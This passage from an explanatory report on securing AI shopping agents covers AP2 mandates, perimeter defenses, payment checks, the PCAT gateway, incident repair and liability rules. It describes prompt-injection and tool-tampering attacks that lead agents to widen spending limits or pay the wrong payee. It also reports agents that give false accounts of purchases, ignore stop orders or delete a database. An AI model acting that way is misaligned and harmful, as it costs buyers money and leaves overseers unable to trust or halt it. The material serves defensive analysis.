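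In simulations, the two checks together stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. A verifier without them stopped none, which is expected because the attacks were designed to test those checks. The speed is the more informative result, because it suggests that the checks are fast enough for merchants to use.

Version 0.2 adds the hash of one merchant's checkout to every closed mandate, so a thief can't use the mandate for a different cart. Preventing reuse of an open mandate still depends on the optional rejection described above.

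### An analysis of version 0.2

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the current design. It lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying it. No complete public deployment existed in August 2026, so Aviv and colleagues built a test system and demonstrated all eight there. The tests show that the faults are possible, but not how often they would occur in a real shop.

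In one demonstration, a buyer wanted a camera for at most $50. An update had weakened the instructions for the agent component that checks mandates against the buyer's request. The merchant's text then gave a plausible reason for a higher limit, and the agent drafted a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on the payee. The screen showed the $80 limit, and the buyer approved it. The merchant charged $80 with valid signatures throughout, because a signed limit enforces the amount the buyer approves, even if the agent set it too high.

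The researchers give a repair for each of the five demonstrations:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| The mandate has wider limits than the buyer stated | Compare the two in ordinary code, and show the buyer the exact maximum and any missing payee restriction |
| A company on a shared tool server passes for another | Tie each tool to one server, and require a signed role with each call |
| A credential provider gives one merchant's token to another | Store the merchant's identity with each token and check it at every lookup |
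| The agent falls back to version 0.1 | Accept only an exact match with the expected version, and otherwise stop |
| The agent supplies its own fraud-risk data | Accept such data only with a signature from an authorized source |

The fallback to version 0.1 would bring back the gaps that Lan and colleagues found.

The ranking behind the eight high-risk threats needs some care. Each score combines S, a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10, with A, a count of how strongly the threat depends on ten features of agents, such as autonomy and tool use:

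score = 0.97 × (S + A) / 2

The factor is 0.97 because the attacks have been demonstrated but are not known to have been used in crimes. Manipulating the agent before it signs has an S of 8.3 and an A of 6.5, which gives 7.2, and high risk starts at 7.0. Reusing a mandate is more severe by the standard measure, with an S of 8.9, but its A of 4.0 for a single agent lowers the score to 6.3, or medium. A shop that fixed only the high-risk threats would postpone fixing the double payments that reuse causes, because they resemble an ordinary software fault.

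Eight outside experts applied the same method to a sample of 25 threats and reached the original risk level in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people can apply the formula consistently, but not that averaging S and A is the right way to set priorities.

Aviv and colleagues also wrote a program that scans AP2 software for these faults. It found 14 of the 18 they tested for. All four that it missed involve a valid mandate that differs from what the buyer meant, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the software is free of such faults, which signatures can't prevent.

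### Signed records in a dispute

Even when mandates fail to stop a bad order, they and the receipts can still serve as evidence. AP2 points out that today's payment systems assume a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent places the order, the merchant has no click to point to, and the buyer may have trouble proving what they asked for.

To examine the record under AP2, an investigator checks the signatures, recalculates the hash of the merchant's checkout and confirms that both closed mandates contain it. They then confirm that each receipt matches its mandate. If every check passes, the documents are evidence of what the buyer and each company saw. A limited token has no comparable record of the buyer's request. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and disputed charges to the merchant and its payment provider.

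The buyer's case over the shoes is strongest when the agent bought them alone. If the open mandate lists only size 10 and the signed checkout contains size 9, the buyer can use these documents to prove that the order broke the agreed limits, without relying on the agent's own account, which may be invented. Card rules and the law still determine who bears the loss.

The same record can count against the buyer. If the agent wrote the identifier for size 9 into the open mandate and the buyer approved it, the signatures support the merchant. In the case of the supposedly waterproof shoes, the mandates would prove only that the buyer ordered that product at that price. To prove that the agent called the shoes waterproof, the buyer would need a record of their conversation, which AP2 doesn't cover.

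AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the documents or how an investigator would obtain them. Aviv and colleagues add that companies could have to destroy the evidence to comply with a duty to delete personal data, and that the signed record of a marketplace purchase may name only the marketplace. A buyer with a complaint about the shoes could then have a full set of valid documents that don't identify the seller.

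## What perimeter security sees and what it misses

Few merchants can check a signed mandate yet, but a shop that takes cards online usually already has a firewall and some kind of fraud check. These are forms of perimeter security, which inspects traffic at the edge of a network or site. They work best against outsiders who look for open servers, send malformed requests or try stolen cards. An agent that orders the wrong shoes has a valid payment token and permission to use the checkout, so its order looks much like any other.

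### What each defense inspects

The shoe order crosses two perimeters because the harness sends it out of the operator's network and into the merchant's. Five kinds of defense may handle it on the way.

A network firewall controls which computers can connect to each other. It compares each connection's source, destination and port (a number that identifies the service) with a list of rules. For example, it might let the harness connect only to the merchant's checkout. A basic firewall doesn't inspect the contents of messages, so it treats an order for one pair of shoes the same as an order for fifty.

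Encryption in transit scrambles the message between the harness and the merchant, so that nobody in between can read it or change it unnoticed. It doesn't inspect the message, and it can prevent other tools from doing so. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that network analysis tools may be unable to read much, possibly most, of a company's traffic. The company can still collect metadata, such as the source and destination addresses, and use it to look for malware, but the metadata doesn't include order details such as the shoe size.

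A web application firewall inspects requests after decryption, usually just before they reach the merchant's server. It looks for known attacks, such as database commands typed into a search box, and can reject requests that don't fit the API's format, such as a quantity of "two" where the API requires a number. A quantity of 2 passes the format check even if the buyer wanted only one pair.

A bot filter is meant to separate people and legitimate programs from hostile programs. Computer Weekly's *What it takes to secure agentic commerce* describes how the security vendor Akamai does this with Visa. Visa verifies the agent's identity and signs its stated purpose, and Akamai checks where the agent connects from and how it behaves. Akamai would block a verified agent that connects from a compromised server, or one that is supposed to be browsing but starts testing card numbers.

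Fraud scoring estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Many systems look for signs of a human shopper. Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* lists mouse movements, click paths and device fingerprints (the settings that identify a particular phone or browser) among these signs. An agent that orders through an API produces no mouse movements or clicks, so those signals are missing whether the order is right or wrong.

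### Six failures and five defenses

The table shows how these defenses would handle six failures. The entries are deduced from what each type of defense inspects, so a particular product may do more.

| Failure | Network firewall | Encryption in transit | Web application firewall | Bot filter | Fraud scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a product code | Passes: approved server and destination | Delivers the code unaltered | Passes, if the code has the right format | Passes: a known agent at normal speed | Passes: an ordinary purchase |
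| The agent forgets the $120 limit and places a $126 order | Passes: same server and destination | Delivers the order unaltered | Passes: a valid checkout request | Passes: same agent, same behavior | Passes: a normal amount, with no ceiling to compare it with |
| An update changes the model | Passes: the model's API has the same address | Delivers the new model's output | Passes, unless the format of the calls changes | Passes, unless the agent's pace or route changes | Passes, unless spending changes sharply |
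| A server writes a secret to its log | No new connection to inspect | Ends before the server writes the log | Passes the valid request that contains the secret | Passes: a known agent | No payment to score until a thief uses the secret |
| Two orders spend one budget | Passes: two permitted connections | Delivers both orders | Passes both, unless the rate limit is very low | Passes: two requests are not a flood | May flag two charges close together |
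| Someone alters the payee | Passes, if the payment provider is the same | Prevents a change on the way, but not at either end | Passes: a valid account in the right field | Passes: same agent | May flag a payee with a bad record |

A defense can tell a right order from a wrong one only if the two differ in something it inspects. Suppose a buyer asks for a size 10 and the agent orders a size 9. The wrong order differs from the right one only in its product identifier, which ends in 9 instead of 10. Either order would come from an approved system, with valid credentials and in the right format. The merchant's firewall can't detect the error because it has no copy of the buyer's request.

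The bank usually doesn't have one either. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains the EMV card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents, meant to make this information available. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that later additions may include "Know Your Agent" and "Agentic Transaction Indicators". For now, a bank can compare the $126 charge with the buyer's past spending but not with the $120 ceiling.

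An invented code that matches no product will fail, but in the merchant's catalog software and not at the perimeter.

The secret in the log is different because the request that exposes it may be correct, and the server writes the log after the request has passed the perimeter. If the operator sends its logs to an outside monitoring company, the firewall handles an encrypted connection to an approved supplier. A bot filter might react later, when a thief uses the secret from an unfamiliar computer.

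Some security vendors acknowledge this gap. Reuben Koh of Akamai told Computer Weekly that the agent's provider has to make sure an agent sent to buy sneakers doesn't come back with two sacks of rice. Akamai sells bot filters and has little reason to understate what they can do, so this is fairly good evidence. Donald Kossmann of Chargebacks911, which sells software for handling payment disputes, similarly argues in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that the industry concentrates on who has access and gives too little attention to whether the agent's decisions still match what the user wants.

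### Where perimeter tools do help

Some of the failures in earlier sections would have been harder to exploit behind a well-configured perimeter. The merchant tools in AP2's Python sample, for instance, accepted calls from anyone. A firewall that allowed connections only from known partners would have blocked everyone else, even without authentication. But any of those partners could still have called every tool, and a shop that wants orders from many agents can't keep its list of partners short. Moltbook could not have protected its database this way, because visitors' browsers connected to it directly.

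An operator can also restrict the harness to a list of approved destinations. In Louck's test of CoralOS, a malicious server supplied the attacker's wallet address, and a harness that couldn't connect to that server would not have received it. The restriction doesn't help when a harmful request goes to an approved destination. PocketOS's agent deleted the database through the API of the company's hosting provider, which might well have been on such a list.

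Rate limits reduce the damage from an agent stuck in a loop. If a faulty harness placed the $118.92 order every two seconds, it would place 1,800 orders in an hour, worth $214,056. A limit of five orders an hour would reduce the total to $594.60, but the buyer wanted one pair, so four of those orders would still be unwanted. A limit strict enough to stop the second order would also stop a buyer who wanted to order something else a minute later.

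Fraud scoring is similarly better at catching large errors than small ones. Koh gives the example of an attacker who turns an instruction to buy $200 of groceries into the purchase of a $5,000 luxury item. That charge would stand out in many buyers' card histories, while a pair of shoes that costs $6 too much would not.

Security checks can miss even a large loss if the seller appears genuine. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns that a fraudulent shop built to attract agents may look legitimate and pass automated checks. If the agent then pays with stored card details, the shop can use them for further purchases. A limited payment token would prevent those, but the buyer would still lose the money spent on the first purchase.

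### Legitimate agents blocked as bots

A merchant could make its filters stricter, but they would block more legitimate orders. In April 2026, Chargebacks911 warned that fraud systems were already mistaking legitimate agents for hostile bots (Financial IT, *Chargebacks911 Warns Merchants That AI Shopping Agents Are Triggering False Fraud Alerts*, 2026). This is plausible because agents lack many of the human signals that these systems check for. However, the company sells a product for this problem, and its announcement gives no figure for how many agent orders merchants or banks decline.

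The vendors also disagree about how agents shop. Chargebacks911 describes agents that work in a browser and produce increasingly human-looking traffic. Sardine, another fraud prevention vendor, reports in *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce* that most agent purchases arrive as structured API requests, which merchants may find hard to tell from messages between their own systems. A merchant can adjust its fraud scoring for a browser agent that moves the mouse oddly, but it needs other evidence, such as a signed identity, to assess an API order.

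There are more figures for traffic than for declined orders, and most come from companies that sell protection against bots:

- Akamai, a security vendor, reports that traffic from AI agents and bots nearly tripled in a year. It counted over 25 billion AI bot requests to commerce sites in two months.
- Imperva, also a security vendor, attributes 51% of internet traffic to bots. Chargebacks911 repeats this figure and adds "of which 37% is considered malicious". If that means 37% of bot traffic, malicious bots produce about 19% of all traffic (0.51 × 0.37), but it could also mean 37% of all traffic.
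- Visa, a card network that promotes its own system for verifying agents, reported in November 2025 that malicious transactions started by bots had risen 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. It gives no totals.

These figures don't show how many purchases agents make, because an agent may send dozens of requests before it buys one pair of shoes, and many AI bots only collect text. *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, The Payments Association's survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers, found that merchants believe agents already buy on their sites. Far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed to respond.

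A filter can be quite accurate and still block mostly honest buyers, because fraud is rare. Suppose agents place 10,000 orders, of which 1% are fraudulent, and a filter stops 90% of the fraudulent orders and 5% of the legitimate ones. It then stops

100 × 0.90 = 90 fraudulent orders

and

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 legitimate orders

About 85% of the orders the filter stops are legitimate. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a merchant needs to measure both kinds of error before making the filter stricter.

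The merchant may not notice the lost sales. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that the buyer may never see the refusal, and the agent may go to another shop. Say a bot filter turns away 100 of 1,000 agent orders before checkout, and banks decline 45 of the remaining 900. The merchant's records show a 95% payment approval rate, although only 85.5% of the original orders went through.

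Signed identities should reduce this error. Akamai supports Web Bot Authentication, an open standard that lets a bot prove who operates it, so a filter can admit a known shopping agent without requiring it to behave like a person. The merchant could then accept more correct orders, but it would also accept those agents' mistaken orders.

### Faults that cross from one layer to another

Mao and colleagues look for these gaps more generally by dividing an agent system into eight layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of its keys and the settlement of payments. For each of the 56 ordered pairs of layers, they ask whether a compromise in the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defenses. They settle on 12 types of attack.

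They consider four of these the most immediate risks:

- A hidden instruction makes the model sign a payment.
- A tool returns false data, and the model bases its decision on it.
- A tool changes the payment details after the model has made its decision.
- A plugin with a hidden backdoor silently alters transactions.

The second and third can lead to the same wrong payment but need different fixes. If a tool gives the agent a false price for the shoes, the operator can check where the data came from or compare it with another source. If the model chooses the right shoes and seller but a tool then replaces the payee, the operator has to compare the final payment with the original decision, because better data won't help. Mao and colleagues note that simple mistakes such as unit conversion errors can have the same effect.

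The grouping seems reasonably consistent. Two people independently assigned the starting and ending layers in a sample of 30 cases, and their agreement on the pair was 0.871 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this figure covers only the 17 cases that both labeled in full. The evidence for the 12 attacks is uneven. Mao and colleagues call two of them speculative: a backdoor in the model that defeats a spending check, and laundering money through gaps in regulation.

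The list covers attacks, mainly those involving cryptocurrency and API payments, so it leaves out several failures that need no attacker, such as an invented product code or a forgotten spending limit. The researchers' question still applies to these failures. When a spending limit is forgotten, the failure starts in the model's context and does its harm at payment, where the bank checks the card and the available funds and finds both in order.

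### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach in which a system checks every request, wherever it comes from. Rose and colleagues developed their version for organizations whose staff and servers are no longer all inside one network. They write that firewalls at the edge can block attackers from the internet but are less useful against attacks from inside. They compare the older approach to an airport where everyone who passes the security checkpoint can move freely around the boarding area, whereas zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to each gate.

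Before it grants access, a zero trust system checks who is making the request, whether that account may use the resource, whether the device is secure, and whether the time, place or behavior is unusual. It then grants only the permissions the task needs. This would have helped with several of the earlier failures. A thief with a secret from CoralOS's log might fail the device or location check, and PocketOS's domain token would not have had permission to delete a database.

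The wrong shoe order can still pass all four checks. The harness has a valid key, its account may place orders, its server has the latest security updates, and the request arrives from the usual place at a normal hour. All of this is true whether the order is for size 9 or size 10. Rose and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that an attacker with stolen credentials may still be able to reach whatever the account is allowed to use. They also warn that an attacker could trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. Their 2020 warning was about agents that manage network security, but agents that shop have the same weakness.

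How often the system checks an agent also matters. NIST's definition of zero trust refers to decisions on each request, but one of its principles grants access per session and allows the check to have been made "sometime recently". An agent that passes a check at the start of the shoe order might then complete all twelve steps without another check, including any that go wrong after context compaction.

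Zero trust principles don't cover anonymous visitors or public services for consumers, because a company can't impose its internal rules on outsiders. An operator can apply the principles to its harness and key store, and a merchant can apply them to its back office and to partners it knows. They mostly don't cover an unknown browser agent that visits the shop, though the merchant can apply some of the principles to registered customers.

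In principle, an access rule could be narrow enough to permit only one pair of shoes in size 10 for at most $120. The system would then need the buyer's request as well as the caller's identity, and it would be checking the order itself. (Lan and colleagues' checks on AP2 mandates, which they also call zero trust, go part of the way by tying each mandate to a task and a merchant.)

### The card industry's guidance on AI

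The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) sets security standards for companies that handle card data. Its main standard, PCI DSS, applies to AI systems as it does to other software. In October 2026 the council added nonbinding guidance called *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. If the guidance and the standard conflict, the standard takes precedence, according to the council's announcement, *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (IT Business Net, 2026).

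According to *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026), the new guidance recommends enforcing access limits through independent controls, such as identity rules and network isolation, rather than relying on the model to restrict itself. It also advises against combining access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. A shopping agent can easily have all three, since it may know the buyer's address, send messages to merchants and read product pages written by strangers. The council recommends dividing such work among agents with different permissions. For the shoe order, one agent could read the product pages and pass on only a product identifier, and a second could place the order without reading the pages. This would keep a hidden instruction away from the buyer's data, but the identifier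 could still be for the wrong shoe.

If an agent can access unencrypted card data, the guidance calls for explicit human approval of any action that involves the data. This condition would not apply to an agent that handles only a limited token or a label such as "the Visa on file". The council also describes agents that act without approval for each action. The organization defines in advance what such an agent may do, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse a change, and one person remains responsible. The guidance recommends repeated testing during use to detect changes in behavior, which could reveal the changed model that goes undetected in every column of the table. It also warns that reviewers who trust AI output too much may overlook its mistakes.

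PCI SSC's earlier guidance, *AI Principles* (September 2025), recommends keeping important secrets away from AI systems and planning for an AI that acts as a "malicious insider". It suggests payment tokens that limit total spending, where the token can be used and how long it lasts, but notes that PCI requirements don't cover such limits. A company could therefore meet every PCI requirement and still charge the buyer $126 for the shoes.

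The same advice recommends logging enough to audit the prompts and reasoning behind an AI system's output, where possible. The harness should first remove any credentials from those records.

In autumn 2026, PCI SSC was still discussing how its rules apply to AI agents. Its *Enhance Your Community Meeting Experience with Interactive Workshops* lists a session on whether PCI DSS requirements apply differently to people and agents.

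## Checks at the point of payment, and repair after a failure

The harness is the best place to check the shoe order because it has both the buyer's request and the model's payment call. Ordinary code can compare the two before any money moves if the harness has stored the size, quantity, price ceiling and delivery date as separate fields. The code must also check the exact call it is about to send, since a faulty tool could change the payee or amount between the check and the payment.

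### Five checks before the money moves

| Check | Failures it stops | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the total | A forgotten $120 ceiling, a late price change, dollars confused with cents | Whether $99 is a good price for these shoes |
| Compare the item with the request | Size 9, a second pair, delivery on Saturday | Whether the shoes suit the buyer or are really waterproof |
| Verify the payee | An invented account, a substituted wallet address | Whether a genuine seller is honest |
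| Reserve the budget | Two orders that spend the same money | Which of the two orders the buyer wants more |
| Ask the buyer when the order crosses a limit | Purchases the buyer doesn't want | Whether the buyer has read the question |

The code recomputes the total by multiplying each price by its quantity and adding the tax and shipping. It then compares the sum with the merchant's total, the amount in the payment call and the ceiling. The $118.92 shoe order passes all three comparisons. If a merchant overstates the tax, the sum still matches the merchant's total, and only the ceiling limits the loss.

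The item check should take the size from the merchant's catalog, not the model's description, because a model that picked size 9 by mistake may well label it size 10. A blank field should count as a failure. Merchants name their categories differently, so "running shoes" is harder to compare than "size 10". Someone has to decide whether a trail shoe counts as a running shoe, and any rule will block some correct orders or let some wrong ones through.

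To check the payee, the code compares the account in the payment call with the merchant that supplied the cart and with a list of approved sellers. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a transfer in euros. This check would expose many substituted accounts, but it doesn't cover card payments.

The database reserves the budget with a single instruction that subtracts 11,892 cents only if at least that much remains. The harness stores the reservation under the order's idempotency key, so a retry finds the existing reservation instead of making a new one. If the bank declines the charge, the harness can release the money. After a timeout, it should hold the reservation until it confirms whether the charge went through.

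When a check fails, the harness can stop the order or ask the buyer to approve it. The harness should ask about a $126 pair, since the buyer may be happy to pay $6 more. It should stop the order if the account number is unknown, because few buyers could tell whether the number is genuine. The buyer may take an hour to answer, so the harness should repeat the other checks after the approval.

### Louck's PCAT gateway

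Few published systems combine several of these checks. Louck built one called PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust), a gateway that inspects the web traffic between agents and commerce services. It works without changes to the platform's own code and makes five checks:

- Marketplace listings and directory entries must carry a valid digital signature from the registry that issued them.
- A request that names a payment address must prove who is behind it, and that party must have the right to use the address.
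- The gateway blocks requests that another website sends through a user's browser, blocks redirects to unapproved sites, and looks for secrets in web addresses.
- Payment software must check and deduct a budget in one indivisible step.
- Sensitive tools, such as the one that completes a checkout, accept only callers that the operator has registered.

Louck ran attacks from the study of CoralOS, uAgents and AP2 with and without the gateway:

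| Attack | Success without PCAT | Success with PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| A fake marketplace supplies false descriptions | 100% | 0% |
| A false directory entry redirects an agent's messages | 100% | 0% |
| A server substitutes the attacker's wallet address | 100% | 0% |
| Another website sends requests through the user's browser | 100% | 0% |
| Two requests spend one payment token | 100% with aligned timing | 0% |
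| An unknown caller uses the checkout tools | 100% | 0% |
| A thief takes a secret from a web address | 100% | PCAT only warns |

In a separate budget test, three simultaneous requests each tried to deduct 60 units from a balance of 100. One succeeded and PCAT rejected the other two. The signature check was the slowest, typically taking 0.21 milliseconds.

PCAT also let through all 10,000 normal requests in a test for false blocks. The true false-block rate for requests like these is probably below 0.04%. The sample had 1,000 requests of each of ten types, including page loads and authorized tool calls, and real traffic would be more varied. PCAT's task is also easier than that of the item check described above, because PCAT doesn't compare an order with what the buyer asked for. It therefore won't block a correct order for looking unusual, but it also won't block the mistaken order for size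 9.

Louck designed both the attacks and the defense, so the zeros mainly show that each check blocks the attack it was built for. Louck found and fixed four flaws in PCAT before releasing it, and recommends an outside review before anyone deploys it.

The gateway only warns about secrets in web addresses, and it has other known gaps. It is not designed to stop manipulation of the model. It can reject an unsigned listing from a fake marketplace, but if a real marketplace signs a dishonest seller's listing, the hidden instructions in it will reach the model. Fourteen of the 33 flaws don't appear in the traffic PCAT inspects, including the unencrypted wallet keys in uAgents and the mandates in AP2's debug logs. The signature check needs registries that sign their listings. The payee check needs a working identity lookup service, and without one PCAT logs the payment address and lets the request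 through.

### What a check costs

A check that compares the items in an order with the customer's request will sometimes stop a correct order. Suppose a shopping service handles 10,000 orders at $80 each, and 0.5% of them are wrong. That is 50 wrong orders, worth $4,000. If the check catches 80% of them, it stops 40 and misses 10, worth $800. If it also wrongly stops 0.3% of the 9,950 correct orders, it blocks about 30.

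So the service prevents 40 wrong orders at the price of 30 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let e be the share of orders that are wrong, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of good orders that it wrongly stops. If a wrong order costs W and a blocked good order costs B, the check pays for itself when

e × c × W > (1 − e) × f × B

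If a wrong order and a blocked good order cost the same, the check in this example breaks even at an error rate of about 0.37%, so it is worth having at 0.5%. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.1%, the same check would catch 8 wrong orders and still block 30 good ones, so an operator should recalculate after every major update.

The two costs are rarely equal. A buyer can usually return the wrong shoes, so the loss may be postage and some time, while a blocked sale may cost the merchant its profit on the pair. A cryptocurrency transfer to the wrong wallet usually can't be reversed, which makes W the full amount and justifies a much stricter check.

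False blocks come mostly from judgments, such as whether a trail shoe is a running shoe, so they are not a reason to loosen the exact checks. Comparing 12,600 cents with a ceiling of 12,000 produces no false blocks if the harness stored the ceiling correctly.

### When to ask the buyer

The service could ask the buyer about doubtful orders instead of blocking them. In the example, the check stops 70 orders, 40 of them wrong. If each question takes 30 seconds, the buyers spend 35 minutes in total, and the 30 correct orders can go ahead. Asking about all 10,000 orders would take about 83 hours.

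Buyers don't always notice a mistake. Suppose they approve half of the wrong orders they see. If the service asks only about the 70 doubtful orders, 20 wrong ones get approved and the check misses another 10, for a total of 30. If it asks about everything, buyers approve 25 of the 50. The extra 82 hours or so prevent only five wrong orders, and that assumes people read routine questions as carefully as rare ones. (The 30 seconds and the 50% are both invented.)

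That assumption is optimistic. Smith's agent said that Smith himself had checked out the cart with the 72 eggs. Repeated requests also wear people down. In 2022 an attacker with a stolen password repeatedly sent login requests to an Uber contractor's phone, and the contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one.

Banks nevertheless favor human approval. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase have also restricted agents. The banks cite safety and unresolved questions of liability, but they have another motive. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Customers may still want some of the friction. In NatWest's *Agentic Payments*, Lee McNabb, the bank's head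 of payments and digital assets, concludes from the bank's research that customers want reassurance as well as convenience.

A question to the user is more useful if it includes the specific problem. Users are more likely to notice an overrun if they read "You set a limit of $120. This order costs $126" than if they see a full cart with an Approve button. The harness, not the model, should write this message from the stored fields, as with AP2's trusted surface.

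### Finding mistakes after payment

Some faults, such as a second charge or an order the merchant later rejects, appear only after payment. An operator can find them by comparing the buyer's request, the merchant's order, the payment provider's charge and the carrier's delivery record. Accounts departments do something similar when they match a purchase order, an invoice and a receipt for the goods before paying a supplier.

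| What the records contain | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| The order differs from the request | The agent chose a wrong value or lost a limit |
| A charge but no order | The merchant's reply got lost, or its software failed after the charge |
| One request, two orders and two charges | A retry carried a new idempotency key |
| The charge differs from the order's total | The price changed late, or software confused the units |
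| An order and a charge, but no delivery by the promised date | The merchant canceled the order, or the parcel is late |
| The delivery differs from the order | The merchant packed the wrong item |

Each of the four records should come from the party that created it. The agent's own report to the buyer is not one of them, because it may be invented. The harness also needs to attach one identifier to the whole purchase. Otherwise, the software will have to match records by amount and date, which fails when two buyers order the same shoes on the same day.

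Differences in timing cause false alarms, since a merchant may charge separately for two parcels and a bank may show a charge as pending for days. The operator can compare the request, order and charge within minutes, then check the delivery after the promised date. Early checks limit losses because an undetected fault keeps repeating. If a service takes 1,000 orders a day at $80 each and a bug duplicates 1% of them, buyers lose $800 a day. A daily comparison would limit the loss to about that amount, but it could reach $24,000 if everyone waited for a monthly card statement.

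If the agent wrongly told the buyer that the shoes were waterproof, all four records will match. A rise in returns or complaints may be the only sign of this kind of mistake.

### The order of repair

Suppose the comparison reveals that, since an update, the agent has been ordering size 9 for buyers who take a 10.

The operator should revoke the payment credentials before anything else. An agent may not respond to an order to stop, as Yue found with the email agent, and calls already in a queue can go out after it stops. If someone has stolen the credential, stopping the agent won't prevent them from using it. The operator then has to confirm that the credential no longer works. Louck reports, for example, that AP2's sample code doesn't check whether a payment token has been revoked.

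Next, the operator stops the agent, along with any scheduled jobs and automatic retries. The operator should save the logs and the model's context before restarting anything, since a restart may erase this evidence.

To find orders with the wrong sizes, the operator runs the item check on every order placed since the update, when the fault became possible. Starting from the first complaint would miss customers who haven't opened the box yet. The operator checks unshipped orders first because the merchant can still cancel them.

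Refunds come last, and they carry the same risks as payments. Each refund needs its own idempotency key so that a retry doesn't pay the buyer twice. The merchant should also check whether the buyer has already disputed the charge with the bank, since a refund and a successful dispute would return the money twice. If the merchant's secret key leaked, the merchant needs a new one before it can send refunds. The agent should stay off until the corrected version passes its regression tests.

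An individual buyer has fewer steps to take. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays advice from Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag: contact the bank, dispute the charge in writing, revoke the agent's access and take screenshots of the transactions. If the agent is still buying things, revoking its access should come first. Painter also suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance to limit the loss.

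### Who bears the loss in the United States

US law protects buyers well when a thief uses their card. *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that federal rules typically limit the buyer's loss to $50 for a credit card and $500 for a debit card. Card network rules usually reduce that loss to zero. The issuing bank reimburses the buyer and can then recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant has good evidence that the buyer authorized the payment.

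The limit on a buyer's losses from unauthorized debit card payments depends on how quickly the buyer reports the problem (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). A buyer who reports a lost or stolen card to the bank within two business days of finding out can lose at most $50. Reporting later raises the limit to $500. If the buyer waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized payment, there is no limit on later losses that an earlier report would have prevented.

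These limits apply only to unauthorized payments, and a wrong order by the buyer's own agent probably doesn't qualify. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and electronic transfers, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that somebody else starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting transfers from that person.

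A buyer could argue that the agent had authority to spend $120 but not $126. The official commentary on Regulation E makes this argument hard to win. When a consumer gives a relative or co-worker access and that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until they notify the bank. An agent that overspends looks similar to a person who exceeds their authority in this way.

However, the rule was not written for software. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and a language model is neither. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access, or treat the order as the buyer's own. Either reading would seem to leave the buyer with the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied agency law, which governs when one party can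 bind another, to autonomous AI.

CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain, however, that a consumer who is tricked into sharing account details has not given anyone access under the rule. The limits therefore protect someone who enters a card number into a fake shopping assistant, but it is unclear whether they protect someone who chose a genuine assistant that a dishonest seller then manipulated with a hidden instruction.

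Credit card buyers can also dispute goods that never arrived or that differ from what the merchant agreed to deliver. This helps if the merchant sent size 9 when the agent ordered size 10. But if the agent ordered size 9 by mistake, the merchant delivered what it sold, and the buyer has to rely on the shop's return policy. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents.

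Some banks have written terms that can hold customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced that from November 24, 2026, the bank may treat requests from a customer's third-party AI tool as if the customer had made them. Michelle (2026), in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, reports similar warnings from other large US banks. However, Benton explains that a bank can't use a contract to make customers pay more for unauthorized transfers than Regulation E allows. The terms matter most when it is unclear whether a payment was authorized, as is usual when an agent gets an order wrong. In December, California began examining whether these terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

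### Who bears the loss in the European Union

EU payment law makes a similar distinction. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer did not consent, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss from a lost or stolen card, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

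A buyer who approved the cart with size 9 in it has consented to the payment. Consent is harder to establish when an agent buys alone, because EU rules generally require approval of an online payment to be tied to a specific amount and payee, and the buyer hasn't seen either. PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, also gives payers eight weeks to reclaim a payment made through the merchant if they authorized it without an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This might cover a $126 charge when the buyer set a $120 ceiling, but the directive predates shopping agents. EU lawmakers reached a deal on its replacement in November 2025, so some details will change.

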